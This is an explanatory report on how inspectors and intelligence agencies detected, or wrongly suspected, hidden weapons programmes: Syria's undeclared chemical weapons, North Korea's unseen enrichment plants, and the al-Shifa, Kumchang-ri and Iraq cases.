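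These totals are a poor guide to how much Syria was hiding, because one issue might concern a minor discrepancy and another a large stock of nerve agent. The 2024 summary describes three kinds of problem. Syria had done research it did not declare, it had made chemical weapons, or filled munitions with them, in unknown quantities, and the OPCW could not fully verify what had happened to significant quantities of agents, ingredients and munitions. Some of that material may no longer exist. As in Iraq, inspectors could not tell from a gap in the accounts whether material had been hidden or had been destroyed without proper records.

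### Attacks after the stockpile had gone

Chemical attacks in Syria continued after 2014 and were stronger evidence than the accounts. By December 2024, investigators from the OPCW and a joint OPCW-UN body had attributed nine chemical attacks to Syria's armed forces and another three, all with mustard agent, to the Islamic State group (ISIS).

Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, reasoned that a state can use chemical weapons only if it has them. The inference is strongest for sarin, which has no civilian use. Aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, long after Syria had supposedly given up its entire stock, so Syria must have kept some sarin or its ingredients, or made more. Chlorine attacks are weaker evidence of a hidden stockpile because chlorine is an industrial chemical that a state may legally own, though using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty.

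In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It also told Syria to declare all its remaining chemical weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the OPCW's members responded by suspending several of its rights in the organisation, but Syria still did not comply.

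### Why justified doubts did not lead to the weapons

Decisions by the OPCW and the Security Council in September 2013 gave inspectors exceptional powers on paper, with "immediate and unfettered access" to any place in Syria. But Assad's government refused entry to the team that identified who had carried out attacks, and to one of the lead experts on the declaration. As access shrank, the OPCW cut its presence in Syria and its spending there by more than 80 per cent between 2018 and 2023. It had no permanent staff there from 2022.

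Syria also had the backing of Russia, which could veto any Security Council measure to enforce the inspectors' rights and argued that the OPCW was acting politically.

Even with better access, inspectors could not have used most of the evidence to work out which building to enter. A gap in the accounts shows how much material is unaccounted for, and bomb fragments from a crater can show the type of weapon and who dropped it, but neither shows where the remaining bombs are. Samples can show only that somebody once handled a chemical at the place where they were taken. A few dozen unfilled bombs can also sit in an ordinary storeroom for years, with no workforce or deliveries to reveal them. To find the bombs, inspectors needed people who knew the location or permission to search many places, and Assad's government controlled both.

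By the end of 2024 the OPCW had established that Syria's declaration was false, but it did not know where the undeclared weapons were or how many Syria had. On 12 December, four days after Assad fled, Director-General Fernando Arias told the OPCW's Executive Council, "we all know that Syria did not declare its full chemical weapons programme".

### Access under the new government

Assad's fall gave the OPCW an opportunity but also put the evidence at risk. Arias warned that air strikes on military sites might destroy evidence or release chemicals, and that dangerous material could go missing. The OPCW wrote to Syria's embassy on 9 December to remind it of the country's obligations, and embassy staff replied that they could not yet forward the letter.

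Inspectors returned in March 2025. According to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025), they visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus on their first two trips, including parts of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, long thought to have been central to the weapons programme. The new authorities helped them take samples and later arranged interviews with people who had worked on the programme.

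Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in its chemical weapons program. Sampson (2026), in *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*, writes that the OPCW gathered this information after Assad's fall. If so, inspectors before then had lacked a good list of suspected sites as well as permission to visit them.

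Counts of the visits differ. Syria's ambassador to the UN spoke of 32 visits, and a Syrian statement quoted by Rudaw refers to 32 suspected sites, with written evaluations of another 14. In May 2026 the OPCW reported visits to "more than 20 locations". The figures would be compatible if inspectors went to some places more than once. Inspectors had seen between about a sixth and a quarter of the declared and suspected locations, depending on which count is right.

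Several results came in before the main discovery:

- **Buried barrels:** Samples taken in August 2025 from decaying barrels under the soil contained a chemical warfare agent. Further samples in January 2026 revealed a second one.
- **Documents:** Syria handed over 34 sealed boxes of papers in January 2026 and three more in March. The last three alone held over 7,500 pages.
- **Missing cylinders:** In early 2026 the OPCW learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo that it already knew about. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

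The cylinders show the limits of a friendly government's help. The new authorities wanted to co-operate but did not fully control every site they had inherited. Fighting in the region caused further delays. In March 2026 OPCW staff left Syria because of security threats, and visits stopped until the situation improved. Syria's ambassador complained that Israeli attacks had halted operations and endangered inspection teams.

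### What inspectors found in May 2026

In early May, the OPCW sent a team to several "high-priority undeclared locations" near the northern coast and in central Syria. It had evidently picked these sites in advance, but did not say in its report that month whether it had learned of them from papers, witnesses or Syrian troops. The team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. In separate places it found chemicals and equipment, along with thousands of pages of documents.

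The OPCW has not published exact locations or a full inventory. In *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, a report by Syria's state news agency, Hammoud (2026) writes that the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* also lists mortars, materials related to sarin and equipment for mixing chemicals.

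A leftover rocket of the type used at Ghouta shows that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but not that Syria used such rockets after joining the convention, because the Ghouta attack happened before it joined. The bombs match attacks that came more than three years after Syria had promised to give up all its chemical weapons, and they support what investigators had already concluded from those attacks.

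In June 2026 Syria's new government amended the country's declaration to cover some of what Assad's government had omitted. It added a production plant, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two stores for the finds. The stores are at Al-Qutayfah and Homs, according to the transcript of a September meeting in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The material was moved there after its discovery, so Assad's government may have hidden it elsewhere.

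UN News overstated the discovery when it described it as closing a long-standing gap in Syria's accounts. The munitions Syria added to its declaration in June were empty, while the OPCW's most serious questions concern large quantities of chemical agent. None of the 19 outstanding issues had been resolved by September. France told the Security Council that the find was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme.

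### Russia's objections

In June, Russia's delegate responded to the discovery by telling the Council that the OPCW was rushing to "assign blame" without an adequate investigation, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. At the same meeting, Britain called the discovery further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other countries.

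Russia gave more detailed reasons in September, pointing out that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war and that ISIS had used chemical weapons. The OPCW agrees that ISIS used them. The new government also has an obvious motive to blame Assad, since its leaders had fought him, and somebody could have moved things in the roughly 17 months between his fall and the discovery. It is therefore reasonable to ask for evidence that others can check.

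But the bombs are hard to explain as rebel weapons. They are made to be dropped from aircraft, which ISIS and the rebels did not have in any useful number, and investigators had attributed the attacks with this type of bomb to Syria's own forces. Russia's argument is more plausible for the rockets and loose chemicals, which a group on the ground could have used. The OPCW may be able to settle more of this once it has analysed the documents.

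Russia also accused the OPCW of dragging out the Syrian case for over ten years to pressure Assad. The discovery is strong evidence against this. If the OPCW had accepted Assad's declaration and closed the case, it would have certified a list that omitted a production plant and dozens of munitions.

States also disagree about how to destroy what inspectors find. In October 2025 the Executive Council approved a faster procedure for destroying weapons on the spot in exceptional cases, which Russia called a dangerous precedent. Nobody can examine a bomb again after it is destroyed, but leaving it in an insecure store risks theft. The OPCW says any such operation must include proper verification and preserve evidence of past attacks. In March 2026 Syria brought together a group of seven countries, the "Breath of Freedom" task force, to help with the work. Russia objects that the group, which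 includes the United States, Britain and France, operates outside the OPCW, though OPCW inspectors still verify the destruction.

Russia did not oppose everything. In September it also welcomed the Executive Council's unanimous decision, taken in July 2026, to restore Syria's rights.

### The first bombs destroyed

At the same July session, the Council approved a detailed plan for verifying the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah. These were "category three" weapons, which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) describes as unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemical weapons. In August, inspectors checked that the inventory matched Syria's new declaration and confirmed that 42 aerial bombs had been irreversibly destroyed. It was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

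The American delegate told the Security Council in September that the August operation covered both bombs and Ghouta-type rockets, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, confirmed only the 42 bombs. Destroying an empty bomb is much easier than disposing of nerve agent, so the operation is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

*La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that at an OPCW conference in The Hague on 23 November, Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, announced the destruction of a first "chemical missile". This may not have been a new operation, because the next day Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias, mentioned only the 42 bombs from August, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

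Dallafior also said that an OPCW team had identified more suspicious equipment in early November, apparently for making or using chemical weapons. She and Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the work. On 25 November Syria's state news agency reported that al-Saleh had met the task force's members and asked for more support to remove the remnants of the chemical weapons (Jeles (2026), in *Syria calls for support to eliminate remnants of ousted regime chemical weapons*).

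## How did North Korea build an enrichment plant unseen before 2010?

North Korea installed about 2,000 centrifuges in an old factory at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, within 19 months of expelling international inspectors. Satellites photographed the complex regularly, but a centrifuge plant looks much like any other workshop from above, and no outside analyst had publicly identified this one. Outsiders learned of it in November 2010 because North Korea chose to show it to three American visitors.

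### The plutonium samples of 1992

Inspectors had already found signs in 1992 that North Korea had made a false declaration, though about plutonium rather than enrichment. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under it until May 1992. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and extracting it from the used fuel is called reprocessing. North Korea declared that it had done this only once, in 1990, separating about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods.

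The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff had handled the purified metal. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how laboratories tested the declaration against these samples.

They could date the reprocessing because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the reprocessing took place. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year and about 14 per cent in three years. The wipes indicated separate rounds of reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

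Another form, plutonium-240, makes up a larger share of the plutonium the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should therefore contain the same share of it, but these did not, so at least some of the waste had to come from other fuel. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which meant it had held more plutonium.

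These tests could not show how much plutonium was missing. If the extra fuel came from a small research reactor, the amount was at most a few tens of grams, but if it came from Yongbyon's main reactor, it could be several kilograms. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gave the amount only as "grams or kilograms". North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with newer waste. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this kind of explanation might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box measurements.

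The missing waste could have resolved the discrepancy. In September 1992 inspectors briefly visited a one-storey building near the reprocessing plant. Older satellite photographs, which they received only later, showed that the building once had two storeys, with trenches running to the plant, before somebody piled earth around the lower storey. North Korea refused to let the inspectors return, saying that the site was military and that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence. In spring 1994 it unloaded the main reactor so fast that inspectors could not select the fuel rods that would have revealed the reactor's history. The discrepancy was still unresolved when the IAEA reviewed it in *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011).

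### Why centrifuge plants are harder to see than reactors

In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme, and inspectors monitored the freeze at Yongbyon until the end of 2002. But uranium enrichment does not require a reactor and can happen far from any building inspectors are watching.

A gas centrifuge is a tall, narrow cylinder that spins a uranium gas at very high speed, so the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect hundreds in a "cascade" and pass the gas from one to the next.

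Reactors are conspicuous because they must release heat. Yongbyon's main reactor produces about 25 megawatts of it. The IAEA can tell from satellite images when operators shut that reactor down, even for a few days, because the flow of cooling water stops. When a newer reactor started up in late 2023, the agency saw steam and melting river ice, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024).

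A centrifuge plant of the size North Korea revealed in 2010 uses little electricity and gives off little heat. Engineers measure enrichment capacity in separative work units (SWU), and modern commercial plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. North Korea said its plant had a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, which at that rate would require about 46 kilowatts on average. Even if North Korea's machines needed five times as much, the plant's power use would be less than 1 per cent of the reactor's heat output.

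The plant's two centrifuge halls together covered only about 1,200 to 1,500 square metres. Iraq's main calutron hall at Tarmiya was at least six times as large, yet even the higher estimates of its planned output are below what North Korea's halls could have produced.

A centrifuge plant also releases very little material. The gas inside the machines is below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak lets air in rather than uranium out. Reprocessing, by contrast, releases radioactive gases that instruments can sometimes detect from far away. Analysts looking for a centrifuge plant therefore depend heavily on evidence of purchases, informants, and samples from equipment or buildings.

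### Signs of enrichment before 2010

Outsiders had several such clues by 2010. The main foreign source of North Korea's technology was Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme and sold its designs abroad. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in 2006 that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. North Korean specialists had also trained at Khan's laboratory.

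Further evidence came from Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and handed over cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. The IAEA found that the cylinders had passed through North Korea, and that the natural uranium in the largest, delivered in February 2001, had very probably come from there. If so, North Korea could already make the gas by then and had not declared it.

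North Korea also tried to buy vacuum parts, electronics and computer-controlled machine tools. In April 2003 European authorities stopped a 22-tonne shipment of strong aluminium tubes that a German company had sold, apparently for North Korea. The tubes were the right size for centrifuge casings, but such tubes also have other uses.

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to an American envoy that they had an enrichment programme. North Korea denied this, and the officials' exact words remain disputed. The quarrel ended the plutonium freeze. By the end of December North Korea had removed the seals and sent the inspectors home, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT.

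The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by mid-decade. By 2007 nobody had publicly identified such a plant, and an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence the programme was continuing. Some caution was reasonable, since American visitors had found only empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri, an earlier suspected site.

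In 2007 North Korea gave American officials samples of aluminium tubing to show that it had used the metal for something other than enrichment, but laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on them. In 2008 they found more traces on some of the 18,000 pages of reactor records that North Korea had handed over. The traces might have come from Pakistani equipment, so they did not prove that North Korea had enriched uranium, and they did not show where an enrichment plant might be.

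North Korea announced in June 2009 that it would begin enrichment on an experimental scale, and in September that the experiments were nearly complete. Outsiders therefore knew by then that North Korea was working on enrichment, but not where or on what scale.

### What Hecker saw in November 2010

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had visited North Korea six times, and each time officials had denied any enrichment work. For his seventh visit, he asked to see the enrichment technology they had since announced. He went to Yongbyon on 12 November 2010 with two Stanford colleagues, John Lewis and Robert Carlin. Eight days later he published an account, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010).

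The hosts first showed the visitors the foundations of a small power reactor, then took them to a building about 100 metres long in the fuel factory. The visitors looked down through windows into two halls from an upstairs observation area. Hecker had expected a few small cascades but saw more than a thousand centrifuges in neat rows. He also saw a control room that would have suited a modern American plant.

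The chief engineer said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, enriching uranium to an average of 3.5 per cent for reactor fuel. He gave few details and told the visitors that the staff had not wanted to show them the plant but had orders to do so. When pressed, he said the rotors were made of an alloy containing iron. Hecker took this to mean that the centrifuges were P-2s, a faster model than the aluminium one Iran was then using in large numbers.

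Hecker later realised that he had inspected the same building in February 2008 to confirm that its old equipment was out of use. It was Building 4, where North Korea had made metal fuel rods. IAEA inspectors had access to the fuel factory until 15 April 2009. North Korean officials said construction began that month and finished a few days before the Americans arrived. After interviewing Hecker, the IAEA agreed that the conversion had taken place after its inspectors left.

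Satellite photographs showed the building's new blue roof but not what was under it. Yongbyon was probably the most closely watched site in the country, and Hecker noted that the plant had gone undetected in the middle of it.

The Americans could not confirm important claims during the visit. They could not count every machine or tell whether the cascades were working, and their hosts hurried them past the monitors. Hecker estimated that each year the plant could make up to 2 tonnes of reactor fuel or, with the cascades rearranged, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It seemed to him to be meant mainly for civilian power, but he warned that another plant of the same size or larger might be making bomb material elsewhere.

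Hecker could not explain why North Korea had revealed the plant. The government may have wanted to be taken seriously as a producer of civilian nuclear power, or to strengthen its position in talks. Because North Korea chose to show the plant, the visit is weak evidence that outsiders could have found it themselves.

### Was there an earlier hidden site?

The speed of the work suggested that North Korea had practised elsewhere. It would have had to install more than 100 centrifuges a month on average, whereas Iran had taken about 20 years to buy, build and run cascades on this scale. Albright and Brannan (2011) wrote in *Disabling North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Program* that if North Korea's statements were accurate, it had done better than Iran in less time and with a more advanced centrifuge. In December 2010 the US State Department said the plant reflected work at one or more other sites.

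North Korea had foreign help, which may explain part of its speed. Albright and Brannan (2011) point out in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report* that Khan had supplied customers with a design for a cascade of 344 P-2 centrifuges. The six cascades at Yongbyon would have held a similar number, about 333 each. North Korea could also have spent years making or buying parts and storing them until it had a building ready. If the plant was not yet working properly in November 2010, its builders had done less in 19 months than they claimed.

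But even with a borrowed design and a store of parts, engineers need to test machines and learn to run them together. They could not have done this in Building 4 while inspectors still had access to it, so an earlier workshop or pilot plant very likely existed. The case for a second full-sized plant was much weaker in 2010. In 2016 Albright's institute suggested that an aircraft factory at Panghyon, west of Yongbyon, had housed early centrifuge work, but no inspector has been able to check.

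### How analysts identified Kangson

The best-known candidate for an earlier plant is at Kangson, on the edge of Pyongyang. According to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA*, American intelligence agencies had long suspected the site. Albright's institute published the site's name in 2018 but not its location. That July, the journalist Ankit Panda and researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, including Jeffrey Lewis, publicly identified a large building there.

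Analysts started from what intelligence sources said about the site and looked for a building that matched. Old satellite images showed that construction began around 2002. The building stood inside a security wall, and its roof was often clear of snow in winter, which suggested that the interior was heated. These features fit an enrichment plant, but they also fit many other guarded factories.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued in 2020 that Kangson was more likely to make centrifuge parts than to enrich uranium, because it lacked some of the supporting infrastructure an enrichment plant would need. As late as August 2024, the IAEA wrote only that the complex shared "infrastructure characteristics" with the plant at Yongbyon. It also reported that North Korea had built an annex to the main building between February and April that year.

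In September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among rows of centrifuges at an unnamed site. Analysts compared the shape of the halls with satellite pictures taken during construction and concluded that the photographs showed Kangson. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in November that the images were consistent with Kangson's main building and its new annex.

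This was much better evidence than snow or walls, and the IAEA now describes Kangson as an enrichment facility. But nobody outside North Korea has shown that Kangson was enriching uranium before the Yongbyon plant opened, and Heinonen could have been right about the building's use in 2020 if North Korea installed the cascades after that.

### The plants of 2025 and 2026

Analysts recognised the next plant much sooner. North Korea began a new building at Yongbyon in December 2024 and finished the outside by May 2025. That August the IAEA reported that the building resembled the plant at Kangson, according to Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*.

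On 3 June 2026 state media showed Kim in another centrifuge hall, again without giving its location. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Grossi found the layout consistent with the new Yongbyon building. In a report dated 28 August, the IAEA identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant. It has centrifuges on two floors and room for up to 28 cascades, according to *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (The Korea Times, 2026). The agency also saw signs that the Kangson annex had started operating in January.

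The IAEA suspected the new building about ten months before North Korea showed the inside. It was suspicious because the building looked like a plant it already knew and stood at a site it was watching. The agency could not have made the same comparison if the plant had been in a converted factory, as in 2009, or under a mountain.

Grossi told the IAEA's board in November that North Korea had put up the shell of another extension to the original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October 2026.

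Estimates of total output depend on assumptions about machines that no inspector has examined. The research group VERTIC estimates North Korea's capacity at about 90,900 SWU a year, more than 11 times the figure Hecker heard in 2010. That would be enough to produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). VERTIC's estimate covers only the plants at Yongbyon and Kangson.

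North Korea may have more enrichment plants than the IAEA has publicly identified. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in 2025 that the North was running four every day, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The IAEA has publicly identified three, two at Yongbyon and one at Kangson, and the newer Yongbyon plant may not have been working when Chung spoke. Unless he counted annexes separately, his total includes at least one working plant that the agency has not publicly identified.

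## When did governments find weapons that were not there?

In August 1998 the United States destroyed al-Shifa, a medicine factory in Sudan, because it believed the factory was helping to make nerve gas. It also suspected North Korea of building a nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but American visitors found only empty tunnels. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had. American analysts had some real evidence each time, but it also fitted an innocent explanation. The United States checked Kumchang-ri before it acted, so that mistake did far less harm.

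### The soil sample at al-Shifa

Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August 1998. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles hit the al-Shifa factory in Khartoum. According to *Sudan Plant*, Mabrey's CBS News report from the week after the strike, US officials said soil secretly taken near the plant contained EMPTA, a chemical whose only known use was in making nerve gas. Sudan replied that the factory made only antibiotics and painkillers. Thousands of medicine bottles and packets lay in the ruins, but a factory can make both drugs and weapons ingredients.

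The public case for the strike rested mainly on that one sample. According to *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), the soil was supposedly collected two months before the attack, and a laboratory analysed it a month later. The government did not publish the laboratory's data or show who had held the soil between collection and analysis. A record of who held a sample matters because soil can be contaminated or mislabelled. The OPCW seals its own samples and sends them to at least two laboratories.

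Even an accurate soil test would have proved little. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that it showed only that EMPTA had been present months before the attack. The soil came from outside the factory, so the chemical could have come from somewhere else. The OPCW also disputed the claim that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, according to a New York Times story relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), which opposed the strike. Participants in the online discussion *Oooops?* (Bizzigotti, 1998) asked whether the laboratory had confused EMPTA with a related chemical, but outsiders had no data to test this.

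American officials had linked the factory to Osama bin Laden, but they did not know that a Saudi businessman, Saleh Idris, had bought it five months earlier. Thomas Tullius, a Boston University chemist, later found no trace of EMPTA or its breakdown product in samples from the site. Kroll Associates, an investigations firm, found no sign of secret activity and no more security than at any other chemical factory, the World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported. Neither was neutral, since both worked for Idris's side. But American officials refused to examine the evidence gathered for Idris or to let independent analysts verify the American evidence.

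Later testimony supported part of the American case. Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, told a New York court about the group's chemical weapons work in Khartoum, and The New York Review of Books called this "partial, but nonetheless striking, corroboration". But his testimony did not show that al-Shifa was involved. Idris's company sued for compensation, and American courts dismissed its claims without deciding whether the intelligence was right. The International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company and Salah El Din Ahmed Mohammed Idris* therefore goes too far in stating that the plant was later proven to have no ties to terrorists.

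The accusation against al-Shifa was probably false, but the United States destroyed the building before anyone could inspect it. The United States had far less evidence than when it rightly accused Libya over Rabta, where it had satellite pictures and evidence from foreign suppliers.

The strike killed one person and injured others. Werner Daum, then Germany's ambassador to Sudan, later guessed that tens of thousands of people had died because the country lost the factory's medicines, but he had no count to support the figure.

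### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

North Korea was digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, 40 kilometres northwest of Yongbyon. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials feared that it would house nuclear work that the 1994 agreement had frozen. The suspicion became public in August 1998. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, blamed the disclosure on leaks by intelligence officials who wanted to influence policy. He noted that North Korea put many kinds of facility underground, and urged an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

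Talks in November failed to get the United States access to the site on terms it would accept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million for a visit, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. It dropped the demand in March 1999, and the United States offered help with growing potatoes. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States was also sending large quantities of food aid, which it described as strictly humanitarian. North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection, according to NTI.

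Fourteen Americans examined the site from 20 to 22 May 1999, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found a large, unfinished tunnel complex with no equipment in it. Nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, according to FAS. The State Department (2000) announced that a second team had found the site unchanged in May 2000.

North Korea had nine months' warning and could have removed equipment, but it could not easily have turned a finished reactor hall back into bare rock. The visits therefore showed that no nuclear plant was there, but not what North Korea had meant to build. A State Department spokesman said the work had not reached the stage where equipment would be expected, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). Critics said North Korea could still convert the tunnels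 later.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had biological weapons, probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no such stocks and no nuclear programme after 1991. The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from the WMD Commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

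The nuclear claim depended on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq began trying to buy in 2001. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center strengthened that view by advising that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed.

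Iraq already had an 81-millimetre rocket that used tubes of the same metal and exactly the same dimensions, and had told inspectors so in 1996. The Army's analysts did not know the rocket's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

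The quantity did not fit a centrifuge programme well either. The Department of Energy calculated that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this narrow type to make enough material for one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets. It found some inconsistencies, since Iraq set demanding specifications for the tubes but also accepted lower-quality ones made domestically. The group attributed the specifications largely to engineers who feared blame if the rockets were inaccurate.

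The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed, on weaker evidence that included reports of uranium purchases in Africa, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from that judgment.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The biological claim rested largely on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ agents in laboratories mounted on lorries. The Germans would not let American officers interview him but shared what he said. According to the WMD Commission, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 and did not try to check his reliability.

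By 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the lorries took, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. In autumn 2002 a foreign intelligence officer told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division argued against relying on him, but a CIA weapons analyst defended his reports as detailed and technically sound, and her view prevailed. CIA officials disagree about how far up the warnings went. Nobody passed them to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

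Three other informants each gave one report that seemed to confirm the story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but it did not withdraw his report, and Powell used the report too. Another informant took back his account in October 2003.

Investigators later learned that Curveball had been fired in 1995, the year he said the programme began. He was not in Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Meanwhile, troops had captured two trailers that the CIA called probable germ factories. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

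### The forged uranium papers

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. An Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the deal in October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted that the documents were genuine, but CIA analysts did not obtain copies for months. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

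When the IAEA received the papers, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. They contained misspelled words, wrong titles and a reference to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its three original reports in April, after the invasion had begun.

The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and found that it had turned down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium in 2001. The Butler review, Britain's official inquiry into its intelligence on Iraq, nevertheless called the British claim "well-founded" in 2004. Britain had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium, and it had intelligence besides the forged documents about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. Iraq's former enrichment chief told the survey group that the visit was to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. The forgeries disprove the reported sale, but they do not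 settle whether an Iraqi official ever raised the subject of uranium.

### What UN inspectors reported before the war

After inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it left the following March. It found no active weapons programme. It did find a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew farther than the UN allowed, and by then it had begun destroying those missiles.

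Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence of mobile germ laboratories. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'* later said the inspectors had been right, but the inspectors had not declared Iraq free of weapons. Blix said in February that an Iraqi document left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. He warned the Council, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but added that they might. The invasion ended the inspectors' work while they were asking for more months to find out.

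### How missing records became hidden weapons

Analysts had good reasons to be suspicious of Iraq. It had hidden its calutrons and germ weapons, and American agencies had badly underestimated both programmes. Iraq had also destroyed weapons in 1991 without recording it, which left gaps in its accounts. Those gaps did not show that any weapons remained, but by 2002 most analysts thought they did.

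They then treated evidence against this view as further deception. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. One CIA memorandum on the mobile laboratories stated that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

A clue is useful only if it is more likely to appear when weapons exist than when they do not. Iraq's secrecy was a poor clue because Iraq had reasons to be secretive whether or not it had weapons.

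Errors about one type of weapon also affected judgments about others. A senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity, until Curveball's reports on germ weapons reversed that shift. The analysts also believed that satellites showed more tanker lorries moving chemical weapons in 2002. But the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites since 2000, so it may have photographed more lorries only because it was taking more pictures. Estimates that relied on these judgments left out the doubts about them.

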